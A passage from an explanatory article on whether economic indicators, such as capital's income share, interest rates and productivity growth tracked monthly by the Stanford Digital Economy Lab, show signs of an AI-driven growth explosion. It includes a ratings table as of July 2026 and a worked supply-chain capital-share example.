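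The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates a similar set of tests every month. It kept three of the six indicators in Nordhaus's published article: productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and productivity gains missing from the national accounts because both are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, and added interest rates, energy use and other series.

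For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019 and measures how far the figures typically stray from it. It then simulates many possible later histories in which the indicator only fluctuates around its 2010 level. If the actual average over the past year is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, the lab calls it strong evidence of a transformation. It counts an average between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral.

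| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity and in energy use; two measures of capital income along supply chains |

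Total factor productivity is output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. None of the indicators was contradictory, but the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a share that kept rising at its old pace can be rated strong without having accelerated. The lab chose this method because it treats the persistence of a trend as evidence. Both strong indicators have continued long upward trends, and capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher markups.

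If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the 12 indicators would fall in the top two categories by chance. Six do, but three of those measure the same shift towards computers and software. The neutral ratings for output and productivity matter more, because faster growth defines a singularity.

Only one rating changed between the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June and July versions. Real interest rates moved from neutral to mild.

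### Capital income along the supply chain

A factory can look highly automated while its suppliers employ many people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore tracks the network-adjusted capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ends up as capital income anywhere in its supply chain. For each dollar of sales,

network-adjusted share = the firm's own capital income + sum of (payment to each supplier × that supplier's network-adjusted share)

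Suppose a robot factory pays 10 cents of each dollar in wages, keeps 40 cents as capital income and spends 50 cents on parts. Capital receives 80 per cent of the factory's own income. If the parts makers pay 70 per cent of their receipts to workers and the rest to capital, the network-adjusted share is only

0.40 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.55, or 55 per cent

If capital's share were 100 per cent, no money would go to workers at any stage, and machines could build more machines without human labour. The lab's figure for electronics manufacturing partly fills the gap that *Explosive growth from substitution* identified in estimates of AI's supply chain.

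That figure is flat or falling slightly. The highest network-adjusted share in any industry is also flat and is below its peak from earlier this century. Higher profit margins would raise both figures even without automation, so the lack of a rise is fairly good evidence that electronics production depends on workers about as much as before.

### Whether the tests would come too late

The tests may give little warning if growth becomes explosive only after automation passes a threshold. On the explosive path described earlier, which ends after 50 years, growth is only 4 per cent after 25 years. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive when capital's share is 48 per cent, so an economist waiting for the share to reach 80 per cent would miss the start of explosive growth.

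Firms also need time to reorganise their work and retrain their staff before they can use a new technology well, so income shares respond long after AI becomes cheap, as Bontadini and colleagues point out. Soto and colleagues note that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its indicators, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". Yet the lab's tracker mostly measures effects that have already happened, because the lab considers forward-looking signs more speculative.

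Interest rates are an exception. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In a simple model, people discount the future by 2 per cent a year and require an extra percentage point of interest for each percentage point of expected growth. The real interest rate would then be 22 per cent if growth of 20 per cent a year were certain. Wachter and Wachter report that 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded only 2.7 per cent, so investors don't regard explosive growth within the life of those bonds as certain, or even very likely.

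Low interest rates are weaker evidence against a small chance of explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI productivity has a 4 per cent chance of jumping each year. Because most years bring no jump, cautious savers still want safe bonds. Even when AI dominates the economy and long-run growth averages about 7 per cent, the safe interest rate rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent. The extra return investors demand on shares rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could hold down bond yields.

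Investment responds sooner than income shares, and it has risen sharply. But it reflects what managers and investors believe, so it can give a false alarm if they are too optimistic. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in other industries. A widening gap could be an early sign that the investment is paying off, although productivity in the exposed industries might have grown faster even without AI. As of July 2026, productivity was growing faster in those industries, but the gap had not clearly widened.
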